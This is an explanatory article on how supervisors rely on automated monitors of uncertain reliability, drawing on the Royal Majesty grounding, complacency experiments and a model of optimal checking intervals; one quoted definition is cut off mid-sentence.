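# Human reliance on automated monitors whose reliability is unknown

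## What it means to supervise through an automated monitor

An automated monitor is a device or program that watches a process and signals when it finds something wrong. Examples include smoke detectors, engine warning lights, and classifiers that screen what an AI model writes. The supervisor, who is responsible for the process, can seldom watch all of it directly. A monitor is meant to free the supervisor for other work, so most of the time the supervisor takes its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. But a broken monitor is often silent too. People who study automated monitoring disagree about when a supervisor may reasonably rely on that silence, and whether relying on it without checking counts as inattention. The grounding of a cruise ship in 1995 illustrates most of their disagreements.

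### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, at about noon on 9 June 1995, bound for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). In the half hour before departure, the navigator tested the bridge equipment and found it in "perfect" condition. At about 12:30 he compared the ship's positions from GPS and Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land. They agreed to within about a mile.

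At 12:52 the GPS signal failed. The antenna cable, which ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge where crew members sometimes walked, had come away from its connector. The signal returned for a few minutes and then failed permanently. The cruise line had configured the receiver to switch to dead reckoning whenever it lost the satellite signal, so it calculated the ship's position from the last known position, heading and speed. This calculation left out wind and current. An east-north-easterly wind slowly carried the ship west-south-west of its planned track, while the receiver kept showing positions along that track.

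The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and showing the letters SOL and DR (no satellite solution, dead reckoning) in characters much smaller than the position figures. But it was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officers probably could not hear it. It also had a switch for a loud external alarm, which the installer had never connected. The receiver marked its data as invalid in the stream it sent to the autopilot, but another firm, STN Atlas, had made the autopilot and had not programmed it to read those marks. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to STN Atlas, the console switched from satellite positions to dead-reckoned ones "without changing its display in any perceivable way".

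Two more alarms might have caught the error. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, using the same gyrocompass and speed log, the two positions would agree however far the ship drifted. The other was a depth alarm, which the officers normally set to sound when less than 3 metres of water lay under the keel. On this voyage it was set to 0 metres, the setting they used in harbour to stop it sounding continually. The NTSB estimated that the 3-metre setting might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

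The officers plotted the ship's position on the chart every hour, as the master required, and the master kept visiting or telephoning the bridge. But the hourly positions came from the GPS, which also fed the console, so the chart agreed with the console. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with the Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the ship running aground 17 miles off its track a few hours later, with the Loran-C showing the right position. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The second officer regarded the Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed.

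At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he saw no need to because the GPS showed the ship on track. After the watch changed at 20:00, lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The red lights were on Nantucket Island and are not generally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. When the master asked whether he had seen the second buoy, he said yes, although he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

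At 22:25 the ship ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket. No one was injured, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the logged times, the GPS signal had first been lost about 33½ hours earlier. The NTSB's figure of "more than 34 hours" is consistent with counting from departure instead.

### What the supervisor does not know

STN Atlas's manual described the navigator as "overseer of the ship's progress and proper functioning of the automatic equipment". That could also describe any supervisor who works through a monitor, who has to know both how the process is going and whether the equipment is working well enough to show this.

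A supervisor who hears nothing from a monitor may not know three things: the state of the process, the monitor's working state (whether it is functioning at all at that moment), and its accuracy (how well it tells hazards from ordinary conditions while it functions). Good information about one of these need not help with the others. For instance, an accuracy figure from a manufacturer's trial applies only if somebody has switched the monitor on, set it correctly and connected it to good data, and it is not evidence that anyone has done so on a given night.

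The depth alarm is the clearest case. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the ship's echo sounder measured depth badly, but the alarm threshold was set to zero, so the alarm could not warn of shallow water. No officer noticed this during the voyage.

The autopilot's position alarm is harder to classify. Its program ran normally all the way to the shoal, and an engineer who tested the buzzer would have found nothing wrong, so one could call its silence a blind spot, which is a matter of accuracy. For the officers, though, "dead" seems the better word. When they left harbour, the alarm could have caught a drifting GPS position. About an hour later it could not, and nothing on the console had changed. The NTSB called this a single-point, "silent" failure. A silent failure is a breakdown that gives the supervisor no sign, so a dead monitor looks like a quiet one. This one was so bad because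 a single loose cable both sent the ship off its track and disabled the alarm that should have caught the error.

The monitor was working, and the receiver's one-second chirp was a correct signal, but it sounded in a room where nobody was listening. The officer at the console was therefore no better off than if the monitor had broken.

### Hits, misses and the base rate

A working monitor can miss a hazard or signal when there is none, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, describe both errors using signal detection theory, the standard account of how people and instruments pick out a signal from noise. Together with the two ways of being right, these errors make four possible outcomes.

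A hypothetical monitor watches a process for 100,000 hours. A hazard is present in 100 of those hours, so the base rate (the share of hours with a hazard) is 1 in 1,000. The monitor signals 95% of the hazards (its hit rate) and gives a false alarm in 1% of the safe hours.

| | Monitor signals | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present (100 hours) | 95 hits | 5 misses |
| No hazard (99,900 hours) | 999 false alarms | 98,901 correct silences |

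Most people would call this a good monitor. Yet it sounds 1,094 times and only 95 of those alarms are genuine, so about 91% of its alarms are false. The safe hours outnumber the dangerous ones so heavily that even a 1% error rate among them swamps the hits. In symbols, with base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

If the monitor stays the same but the base rate rises to 1 in 10, there are 9,500 hits and 900 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms are genuine. Nobody can work out from a monitor's accuracy alone how often its alarms will be worth acting on, because that also depends on the base rate.

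A designer can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more events. Onnasch and colleagues note that designers of alarm systems tend instead to set the thresholds very low, and that in safety-related work a missed event usually has worse consequences than a false alarm. People who supervise monitors for rare hazards can therefore expect many false alarms.

The same table shows that silence is much more reliable. Only 5 of the 98,906 silent hours contained a hazard, or about 1 in 19,800. Before the supervisor consults the monitor, the risk in any given hour is 1 in 1,000, so silence cuts the risk about twentyfold *if the monitor is working*.

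If the monitor has instead failed silently, then over the same 100,000 hours it produces no hits, 100 misses, no false alarms and 99,900 correct silences. Its silence leaves the risk unchanged at 1 in 1,000. Its output still matches the facts more often than the working monitor's, 99.9% of the time compared with 99.0%, because it never raises a false alarm and there is so little to miss. A single quiet hour barely helps to tell the two apart, because the working monitor is silent in 98.9% of hours and the failed one in all of them.

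If a monitor catches 95% of hazards when working but is broken a tenth of the time, and its breakdowns are unrelated to the hazards, its long-run hit rate is 85.5%. That average is useful to someone who insures a fleet, but on any given night the officer on watch has a monitor whose hit rate is either 95% or zero, and does not know which. Engineers can partly address this with a proof test, which operates a safety device to check for silent failures. For learned monitors, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written rule, the 95% may also be in doubt.

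### Reliance and compliance

A supervisor can trust a monitor both when it signals a problem and when it does not, and the two kinds of trust behave differently. Compliance is acting on a signal, while reliance is treating the absence of a signal as a sign that nothing is wrong. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, saw signs of this difference in an experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and made it the centre of a later analysis, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). His example was a simplified cockpit warning light for ice in the carburettor, which can cause an engine to fail. A pilot complies by turning on the carburettor heating when the light comes on, and relies on the warning by leaving the heating off because the light is dark.

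Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that someone who does nothing while the monitor is silent is relying on it only if the silence is the reason they do nothing. They also link undue compliance to errors of commission, in which people act on a false alarm, and undue reliance to errors of omission, in which people overlook a hazard that the monitor has missed.

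False alarms mainly affect compliance. According to Onnasch and colleagues, people who have learned that most alarms are false respond late, and in extreme cases stop responding. Misses mainly affect reliance, since people who know that the monitor misses things go back to checking the raw data themselves. But supervisors can make this correction only if they find out about the misses, and a silent failure hides them.

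The Royal Majesty's officers were well practised in compliance. On earlier voyages, interference or an obstructed antenna had sometimes made the GPS positions jump, which the crew called "chopping", and the jumps usually set off the autopilot's position alarm. The officers had learned by trial and error which steering mode to select before acknowledging the alarm. But the same experience gave them reason to expect an audible alarm whenever the GPS signal was bad. The small letters on the receiver were the primary indication of its status, and the alarm was only a backup. In the NTSB's view, the crew had come to use the backup in place of the primary, a pattern that Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had warned of in aviation in 1980. On 10 June the alarm never sounded, so the officers' readiness to act on it could not help them.

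*One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (Nautical Institute, 2025) describes a more recent case in which a GPS receiver also lost its signal and some of the displays continued by dead reckoning. This time, several alarms were sounding as the watch changed, so the officers had something to investigate. The officer going off duty had seen the fault before and assumed that his relief understood it. A supervisor whose monitor has failed silently has no such prompt and must decide to check without one. The dispute over monitors of unknown reliability is therefore mainly about reliance.

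The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the grounding names the officers' "overreliance" on the bridge's automated features, the cruise line's failure to train the officers, defects in the system's design and in the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on what the lookouts told him. The word "overreliance" implies that there is a right amount of reliance, and Alberdi and colleagues warn that such terms may reflect a misunderstanding of why people miss what their computers miss.

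There are three positions on how much a supervisor should check a monitor and who is responsible when that amount is wrong. One is that a supervisor who relies on a monitor without checking it has let their attention lapse, even if the monitor has never failed before. Another is that attention is scarce, and when a monitor is good, the supervisor's attention can be best used elsewhere. The third is that the fault lies with whoever built or imposed the arrangement, since they decided what the supervisor could see and how much time they had to look.

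## The case that unchecked reliance is a failure of attention

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others about incidents in American aviation that could have ended badly. The ASRS defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an ..." (quoted in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a research review by Gawron, 2019).

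The word "unjustified" matters because a supervisor can be right that all is well and still be complacent, if they have no good reason to think so. People who regard unchecked reliance as a lapse hold that a quiet monitor is not a good enough reason, because a dead one would be just as quiet. They can add that the supervisor is there largely because the monitor may fail. Someone who looks at the process only when the monitor signals can weed out false alarms but will never catch a hazard that the monitor misses. A long run without trouble does not remove the need to check, since part of the supervisor's job is to notice when the run ends.

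On this view, the officers of the Royal Majesty were already inattentive when they began plotting hourly positions from the GPS without comparing them with the Loran-C, long before the ship was in danger. Comparing the two would have taken little effort, and by the second afternoon it would have shown that the ship was miles off its track.

### Defining complacency by what people do

Self-satisfaction is hard to observe, and an investigator who knows that a crew missed something can easily read it into their behaviour. Earl Wiener, who with Renwick Curry had warned about crews treating backup alarms as primary ones, asked in the title of a 1981 paper whether complacency was a useful term for air safety. Pilots and investigators used the word freely, but nobody had yet shown in a laboratory that people who supervise automation miss things they would otherwise catch, and Wiener called for experiments.

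Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed, many of them Raja Parasuraman's own, and gave a working definition of complacency that does not depend on how the person feels. A person is complacent if they are monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and the system's performance suffers as a result, usually because they miss a fault or respond to it too late. This definition excludes someone who rarely checks but does not harm performance by it, as well as someone who checks at the proper rate and still misses a fault.

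The "overreliance" that the NTSB blamed for the grounding is a closely related idea. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions.

### Two early attempts that found little

In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning a system in which computers would detect conflicts between aircraft, with controllers as backup. Two researchers at its medical institute studied whether controllers in that role would grow complacent.

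In their first attempt, reported in *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's) on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring* (1982), Thackray and Touchstone had sixteen experienced controllers watch a simulated radar screen for two hours and press a button whenever an aircraft's altitude went outside set limits. Half of them then corrected the altitude themselves. The other half waited for the computer to correct it and had to step in only if it failed to, which never happened. The controllers with the computer's help seemed somewhat slower to spot the changes, but with eight people in each group, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

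The design was weak as a test of reliance because both groups still had to find every deviation themselves. The computer took over only the correction, so the controllers had no monitor whose silence they could rely on.

In the second experiment, reported in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) asked forty students to watch sixteen aircraft on two flight paths for two hours and report any two at the same altitude on the same path. Twenty students worked unaided. The other twenty had a computer aid that flagged such pairs. The experimenters told them that the aid would miss a few and that catching those was an important part of the job. The aid missed two conflicts, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

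On these two conflicts, the aided students made 35 of 40 possible detections (87.5%), and the unaided students made 36 of 40 (90%). The researchers had expected the aided students to do worse, increasingly so as the session went on. All the misses in both groups came in the last half hour.

The aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to find the early conflict, and the unaided students took 14.1 seconds. A few of the aided students took a very long time, but each conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so slow detections still counted. By the end of the session the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap had narrowed mostly because the unaided students had slowed down.

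The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 40 observations on each side, it could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points in the detection rate. Thackray and Touchstone cautioned that the students might have worked hard as backups because they had been given that role so explicitly, and that a final answer might need long field studies in which failures are rare.

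Later work made another possible explanation for the result more convincing. The students' only task was to watch the screen. The aid saved them some effort, but they had no other use for it, so they may have kept looking at the aircraft.

### Steady automation and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested forty people across two experiments, using four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants had to keep a moving marker on target by hand, manage the fuel supply, and supervise an automatic routine that monitored the engines for faults, all at the same time. When the routine missed a fault, they had to notice it themselves.

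The routine's hit rate stayed the same throughout for some participants, at 88% for half of them and just over 50% for the rest. For others, it switched between the high and low rates every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes the groups had drawn apart. Participants whose automation was constant caught 33% of the faults that it missed, while those whose automation varied caught 82%. To see what this means in practice, suppose that an 88% monitor faces 100 faults and misses 12. A supervisor who catches a third of those lets 8 faults through. One who catches 82% of them lets through about 2. (The two detection rates are averages over participants with better and worse automation, so this is only a rough guide.)

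In the other experiment, monitoring was the only task. Detection was then nearly perfect, whether the automation's reliability was constant or not.

These results support the view that unchecked reliance is a lapse. People with nothing else to do caught almost every fault, so the faults must have been visible and the display readable. The participants with varying automation caught most of the faults while also steering and managing fuel, so the workload did not make the job impossible. The remaining participants had the same display and workload but missed two-thirds of the faults. The most likely explanation is that only about 20 minutes of consistent behaviour by the automation led them to look at the engines less often.

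The 1993 experiment also suggests why the FAA study found so little. A steady monitor seems to do the most harm when the supervisor has other work to attend to, which is also when a monitor is most useful.

### Automation that fails only once

A routine that misses one fault in eight, let alone nearly half, is far less reliable than anything an airline would install. A pilot may supervise a warning system for years without seeing it fail. Results from such unreliable routines may therefore not apply to the automation people rely on in practice.

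Robert Molloy and Parasuraman responded in 1996 with an experiment in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Participants doing all three flight tasks were worse at detecting this failure than at detecting engine faults when they watched the engines without automation. They were also more likely to catch it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Participants who had only the engines to watch did equally well early and late.

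In a second example, twenty people drove a simulated car on an automated highway, where the car controlled its own speed and could follow the one in front very closely. During one stretch the automation failed, and unless the driver took over, the gap to the car ahead would shrink to 10 centimetres. Only half the drivers took over. The drivers' heart rates and their own ratings showed that they had been less activated, and had made less mental effort, when the car was driving itself. Still, a driver who did nothing may have seen the gap closing and expected the system to recover, which would be overreliance without inattention.

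Single failures are a much better model of the silent breakdowns that worry supervisors. They are also hard to study, because each participant can be surprised only once and so provides only one yes or no. Half an hour is also short compared with years of good service. If people check less as an uneventful session goes on, they would presumably check even less after an uneventful decade, but these experiments cannot establish that.

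### Experienced controllers

The effect may be limited to students, who have little experience and nothing at stake. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots and controllers share the work of keeping aircraft apart. An automated aid helped the controllers detect conflicts.

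When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. With an imperfect aid, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than with no aid. Eye-movement recordings showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often. These recordings fill a gap in the earlier experiments, which had counted missed failures and inferred from them where people's attention had gone. Someone could equally well have missed a failure by looking at the screen and misreading it.

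The controllers' job closely resembled the one in the 1989 FAA study, which had found almost no difference in detection. But the students in that study had only the radar to watch, whereas the controllers in the free-flight simulation also had other duties. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded from the wider literature that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that both experts and novices show it, and that simple practice does not remove it.

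Reports from real flights fit this pattern. Gawron describes Debra Jones and Mica Endsley's analysis of 143 ASRS incidents from 1986 to 1992 in which someone had lost track of the situation. The most common error was a failure to monitor, and its most common cause was distraction by other tasks, ahead of overreliance on automation. In the best-known accident of this type, near Miami in 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude.

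The finding about practice makes the problem more serious, since it shows that it goes deeper than a beginner's carelessness. But the finding is also awkward for the view that these people are at fault, because people do not usually blame someone for a failing that experience cannot cure. A defender of the view can reply that in the 1993 experiment, the participants with varying automation had no special training and still caught 82% of the faults the automation missed. They evidently could divide their attention well enough when they had a reason to.

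### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists had mostly studied complacency separately from automation bias, the use of an automated aid's output in place of one's own search for information. They studied complacency in people who supervise automation while doing other things, and automation bias in people who make decisions with a computer's advice. They attributed errors from automation bias to a mental shortcut. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

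Complacency and automation bias overlap most clearly when an aid gives no warning of a developing hazard and the supervisor does not attend to available information about it. Researchers who study complacency would say that the supervisor missed a failure of the automation, while those who study automation bias would call the same event an error of omission.

When a person makes an error of commission, such as acting on a false alarm, there is also usually other information that would have shown the aid to be wrong. The person may not have looked at it, or may have looked without taking it in. The definition of complacency refers to how often people check, so it may not cover a supervisor who glances at a display at regular intervals but gives it too little thought.

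In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, how much attention a person gives to checking depends on the person, the situation (especially the workload), the automation and what has happened before. When a supervisor checks less and sees nothing go wrong, they have saved effort, so they may check less again. Noticing a failure would interrupt this, but checking less makes them less likely to notice one.

How much people say they trust automation is only weakly linked to how well they monitor it, which suggests that complacency is not mainly a feeling of security. People are also poor judges of their own attention. In the 1989 FAA study, students with the aid rated their effort and attentiveness about the same as students without it, even though they took twice as long to find the first conflict. The controllers in the 1982 study said at the end that they felt attentive, although they had become slower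 to detect altitude changes in the final half hour.

Questionnaires about general attitudes do somewhat better, though it is unclear what they measure. Gawron reports a 2001 experiment in which Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues gave forty students a scale of "complacency potential", with items such as whether cash machines save time. The students then did much the same three tasks as in the 1993 experiment. Those who scored above the median were worse at monitoring the automation, but they were also worse at the tracking task, which they did by hand. Their scores correlated strongly (0.71) with answers to a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The scale may therefore have picked out people whose attention wanders in general, whether or not they trust machines too much.

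### Missing more and checking too little

The experiments show fairly convincingly that people miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is steady and they have other work to do. The eye-movement results suggest that they miss more because they look less. But people are complacent, by definition, only if they look less than some standard requires, and the experiments do not establish what that standard should be.

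Suppose each fault stays on the display for 10 seconds, faults occur at random moments, and the supervisor glances at the display at regular intervals and recognises any fault they see. If they glance every 30 seconds, they will catch a third of the faults. To catch about 83%, they must glance every 12 seconds, or two and a half times as often. These detection rates are close to those in the 1993 experiment, although the calculation does not reconstruct what the participants did.

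The extra glances take time away from steering and managing the fuel, which is clearly worthwhile if a missed fault would destroy an engine. But if a missed fault would only lose a few points in a simulation, and a lapse in steering would lose more, a supervisor who catches only a third of the faults may have divided their attention sensibly. It is impossible to tell from the detection rate alone which case applies.

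One possible standard is how well people do without automation, which the FAA researchers, Molloy and Parasuraman, and Metzger and Parasuraman all used. People can demonstrably meet this standard, but it seems too strict as a general rule. Monitors are meant to let supervisors spend less time watching, and a supervisor who has to watch as closely as before gains little except a second chance to notice problems. Neville Moray proposed instead comparing people's rate of checking with the best possible rate, given the time and effort each check takes. Other critics doubt that a better standard would fix the concept of complacency, which they call a "folk model" that renames the missed failure and then treats the new name as its cause.

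Defenders of the attention view can still appeal to the time course of the 1993 experiment. The engines and the other tasks were the same after 20 minutes as at the start. If participants with constant automation checked about as often as they should at first and much less later, they needed a reason for the change, and the only relevant thing they could have learned by then was how the automation behaved. Whether they were inattentive therefore depends on whether 20 minutes of steady behaviour was good enough evidence for checking less, given how serious a missed fault would be.

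## The case that infrequent checking can be reasonable

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people divide their attention, and Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer who works on automation, argued in 2000 that the complacency experiments had measured the wrong thing. Moray returned to the argument in a short paper in 2003. The experimenters had counted the failures that people missed. But someone with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even a person who divides their attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. A missed failure does not prove complacency unless the experimenter also works out how often the person should have looked and shows that they looked less often.

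Moray and Inagaki also disliked the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. Their point about attention holds even if the design is not at fault, because if the best rate of checking is low, a failure can go unnoticed without anyone having done anything wrong.

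### Complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour

Moray called a supervisor complacent if they check less often than the best rate, sceptical if they check more often, and "eutactic", from the Greek for "well ordered", if they check at the best rate. These terms describe how a person divides their attention, whatever the result, so a complacent supervisor may catch every failure by luck and a eutactic one may still miss one.

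The downside of checking too often is easy to overlook because it seldom leaves anything to investigate. A supervisor who rechecks a good monitor every few minutes will catch nearly every failure and look conscientious, but will leave other work undone. If that neglect leads to an accident, investigators are unlikely to trace it to too much checking.

Earl Wiener's 1981 paper, which Aerossurance also quotes, listed experience, training and knowledge among the causes of complacency, although these are supposed to prevent accidents. This is unsurprising on Moray's account, because people learn from experience which checks rarely find anything, and they may be right to make those checks less often.

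The argument also covers a supervisor who stops watching the process and relies on an alarm to detect problems. If the alarm is good enough, the best rate of checking may be so low that the supervisor can finish a shift without a single check and still be eutactic. A supervisor who checks less often than the alarm's quality warrants still falls short of Moray's standard.

Researchers who kept the word "complacency" have often accepted optimal monitoring as the standard, at least in principle. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". They developed a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent. It may predict who will check less than others, but it cannot establish the optimal rate of checking for a particular system.

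### How often to look at a dial

The idea of a best rate of looking comes from research on instrument panels. In the 1950s and 1960s John Senders, an American psychologist, studied people watching banks of dials with wandering pointers. He borrowed a theorem from communication engineering: if a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second, 2W evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct it. For example, if a pointer's fastest swing back and forth takes 10 seconds, reading it every 5 seconds captures all of its movement, and looking more often adds no information.

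Senders found that people looked more often at the faster dials, roughly as the theorem predicts. The time before they look at a dial again varies with where the pointer was and how fast it was moving. They follow the theory more closely when the fast dials are in the middle of the panel, where looking at them takes less effort.

The position error on the Royal Majesty was a slow signal in this sense, because the ship drifted off its track at only about half a mile an hour. An officer who compared the GPS and Loran-C positions just once every six hours would have caught the error in time to save the ship. The first comparison after the failure would have shown a gap of up to three miles, and the second would have shown a gap too large to mistake for the usual disagreement of about a mile.

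Senders's rule gives the rate at which someone must look to know where the pointer is, whether or not that is worth knowing. It also assumes that the signal changes smoothly, so it does not fit sudden breakdowns. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added the value of looking to the calculation in *On how often the supervisor should sample* (1970). What a supervisor learned from the last look becomes less useful as it ages, but looking again takes time and effort. The best interval minimizes the combined loss from outdated information and from looking.

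### Working out the best interval

A simple model of this trade-off shows how a good monitor affects how often a supervisor should check. Suppose the supervisor checks a process every T hours. Each check costs c, including the value of whatever else the supervisor could have done with the time. Faults that the monitor misses occur at random, averaging m per hour, and each one costs L per hour until the next check finds it.

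Checking costs c/T per hour. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unseen for half the interval and costs LT/2. There are m such faults an hour, so the total cost per hour is

c/T + mLT/2.

As the checks get further apart, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope with respect to T is zero, that is, where −c/T² + mL/2 = 0. Solving for T gives

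T = √(2c/(mL)).

At this interval the two terms are equal, so the supervisor loses as much to checking as to undetected faults. A supervisor who loses almost nothing to undetected faults is therefore checking too often.

Suppose a check costs 0.5, an unseen fault costs 100 an hour, and faults occur at a rate of 0.01 an hour. Without a monitor, every fault is missed, and the best interval between checks is √(1/1), or 1 hour. A monitor that is certain to work and catches 99% of faults reduces m, the rate of missed faults, to 0.0001 an hour. The best interval is then √(1/0.01), or 10 hours. The monitor misses only a hundredth of the faults, but the supervisor should still check a tenth as often, because the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of m.

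The third row of the table is for a supervisor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the same monitor is dead. The last column is the number of checks during an eight-hour watch, not counting the one when the supervisor takes over and the one when the relief arrives.

| | Escaping faults per hour (m) | Best interval | Lowest cost per hour | Best number of checks during the watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
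| No monitor | 0.01 | 1 hour | 1.00 | 7 |
| Monitor certainly working | 0.0001 | 10 hours | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5% chance that the monitor is dead | 0.000595 | 4.1 hours | 0.24 | 1 |

If the monitor is known to work, the supervisor does best to leave the process alone during the watch. About once in 10,000 hours, a fault will escape the monitor and run for several hours before anybody sees it. An investigator would correctly find that the supervisor had not looked at the process since the watch began, but the supervisor would still be eutactic, because not looking was the best policy.

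Checking the monitored process every hour, as if it had no monitor, would cost 0.505 an hour, about five times the minimum. Checking an unmonitored process only every 10 hours would cost 5.05 an hour, which is also about five times its minimum. Checking too often is therefore proportionally as wasteful as checking too rarely, although checking too rarely is worse in absolute terms here because more is lost when faults escape.

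### If the monitor may be dead

If there is a 5% chance that the monitor is dead, the supervisor has to average two rates. A working monitor misses 0.0001 faults an hour, and a dead one misses 0.01. The average is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.000595 an hour, which gives an interval of about 4.1 hours. The supervisor should therefore check more than twice as often as they would if they were sure the monitor was working.

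The possibility that the monitor is dead accounts for 84% of the faults that this supervisor can expect to escape. Raising the monitor's hit rate from 99% to 100% would lengthen the best interval between checks only from 4.1 to 4.5 hours, while reducing the chance of a dead monitor from 5% to 1% would lengthen it to 7.1 hours. A supervisor deciding how often to check should therefore care much more about whether the monitor is working than about the last percentage point of its hit rate.

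Misses also tend to come in clusters, which the average doesn't show. A working monitor will probably catch all of the 10 or so faults that occur in 1,000 hours, but a dead one misses every fault. Supervisors who might not survive several missed faults in a row have reason to check more often than every 4.1 hours.

Supervisors also have reason to change the interval when they learn something new. If a check finds a fault that the monitor didn't report, the probability that the monitor is dead rises from 5% to about 84%, and the best interval between checks falls to about 1.1 hours. Until then, supervisors have only the monitor's silence and its past record as evidence, and how strong that evidence is is a separate problem.

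### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that faults arrive at a steady rate and remain until somebody checks, that a supervisor who checks always recognises them, and that the harm builds up evenly. If a fault does all its damage in the first minute, no practical schedule of checks will help.

Many faults get worse the longer they last. If the harm grows with the square of the time a fault goes unseen, the best interval between checks varies inversely with the cube root of the fault rate instead of the square root. A monitor that stops 99% of faults then still justifies less frequent checks, but they should be only about 4.6 times as far apart, instead of 10 times.

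A supervisor who uses the wrong numbers will get the wrong interval, and it matters which number is wrong. In a 2012 conference paper summarised by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed asking whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it, instead of talking about complacency. In the formula's terms, someone who does not perceive the risk has set m or L too low, while someone who accepts it may have the facts right but consider checking very burdensome.

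Aerossurance gives the example of a near miss on the railway near Doncaster in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work while trains were running, without incident, and after lunch they did so again. They all agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. They had treated one uneventful walk as evidence that the risk was low. No automated monitor was involved, but supervisors of monitors can easily make the same mistake. Moray's argument does little to justify it, because infrequent precautions are reasonable only when the risk is low or there is good reason to think it is.

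### A model of the laboratory task

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to work out the best strategy for people doing several flight-simulation tasks at once, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks so that they could compare what people did with the strategy that had the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was.

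They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain these participants' poor overall performance. Complacency would presumably have made their monitoring worse over time.

The best evidence for the attention view was that people with steady automation seem to check less after about 20 minutes than at the start. If checking less made their monitoring more efficient, it looks more like learning than a lapse. But even if they improved, their monitoring was still inefficient, which can come from looking too little, too much or at the wrong moments.

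The finding that reliability makes no difference appears to contradict the formula, in which a better monitor always justifies a longer interval between checks. The results probably differ because the faults behave differently. In the formula, a fault remains until the supervisor finds it, and the loss depends on how long that takes. In flight simulations of this kind, a fault typically shows on the display for a few seconds and then clears, so the participant either catches it or misses it.

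Suppose each fault shows for a time d, and a missed fault costs a fixed amount K. A person who looks at regular intervals of T, no shorter than d, catches a fraction d/T of the faults. The cost is then

c/T + mK(1 − d/T), or mK + (c − mKd)/T.

If c is less than mKd, looking is worthwhile and the person should look once every d. If c is greater, they should never look. The automation's reliability enters through m, so it affects only whether they should look, not the interval between looks.

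In a simple example, each fault is visible for 10 seconds. One automated routine misses a fault every 300 seconds on average, and a worse one misses a fault every 75 seconds. A person who looks every 10 seconds will find a fault the routine missed about once in 30 looks with the better routine and once in 7.5 with the worse. If missing a fault is 50 times as bad as having to look once, the person should look every 10 seconds with either routine. If it is only 5 times as bad, the person should never look with either. The routine's reliability changes the best strategy only when missing a fault is between 7.5 and 30 times as bad as having to look once.

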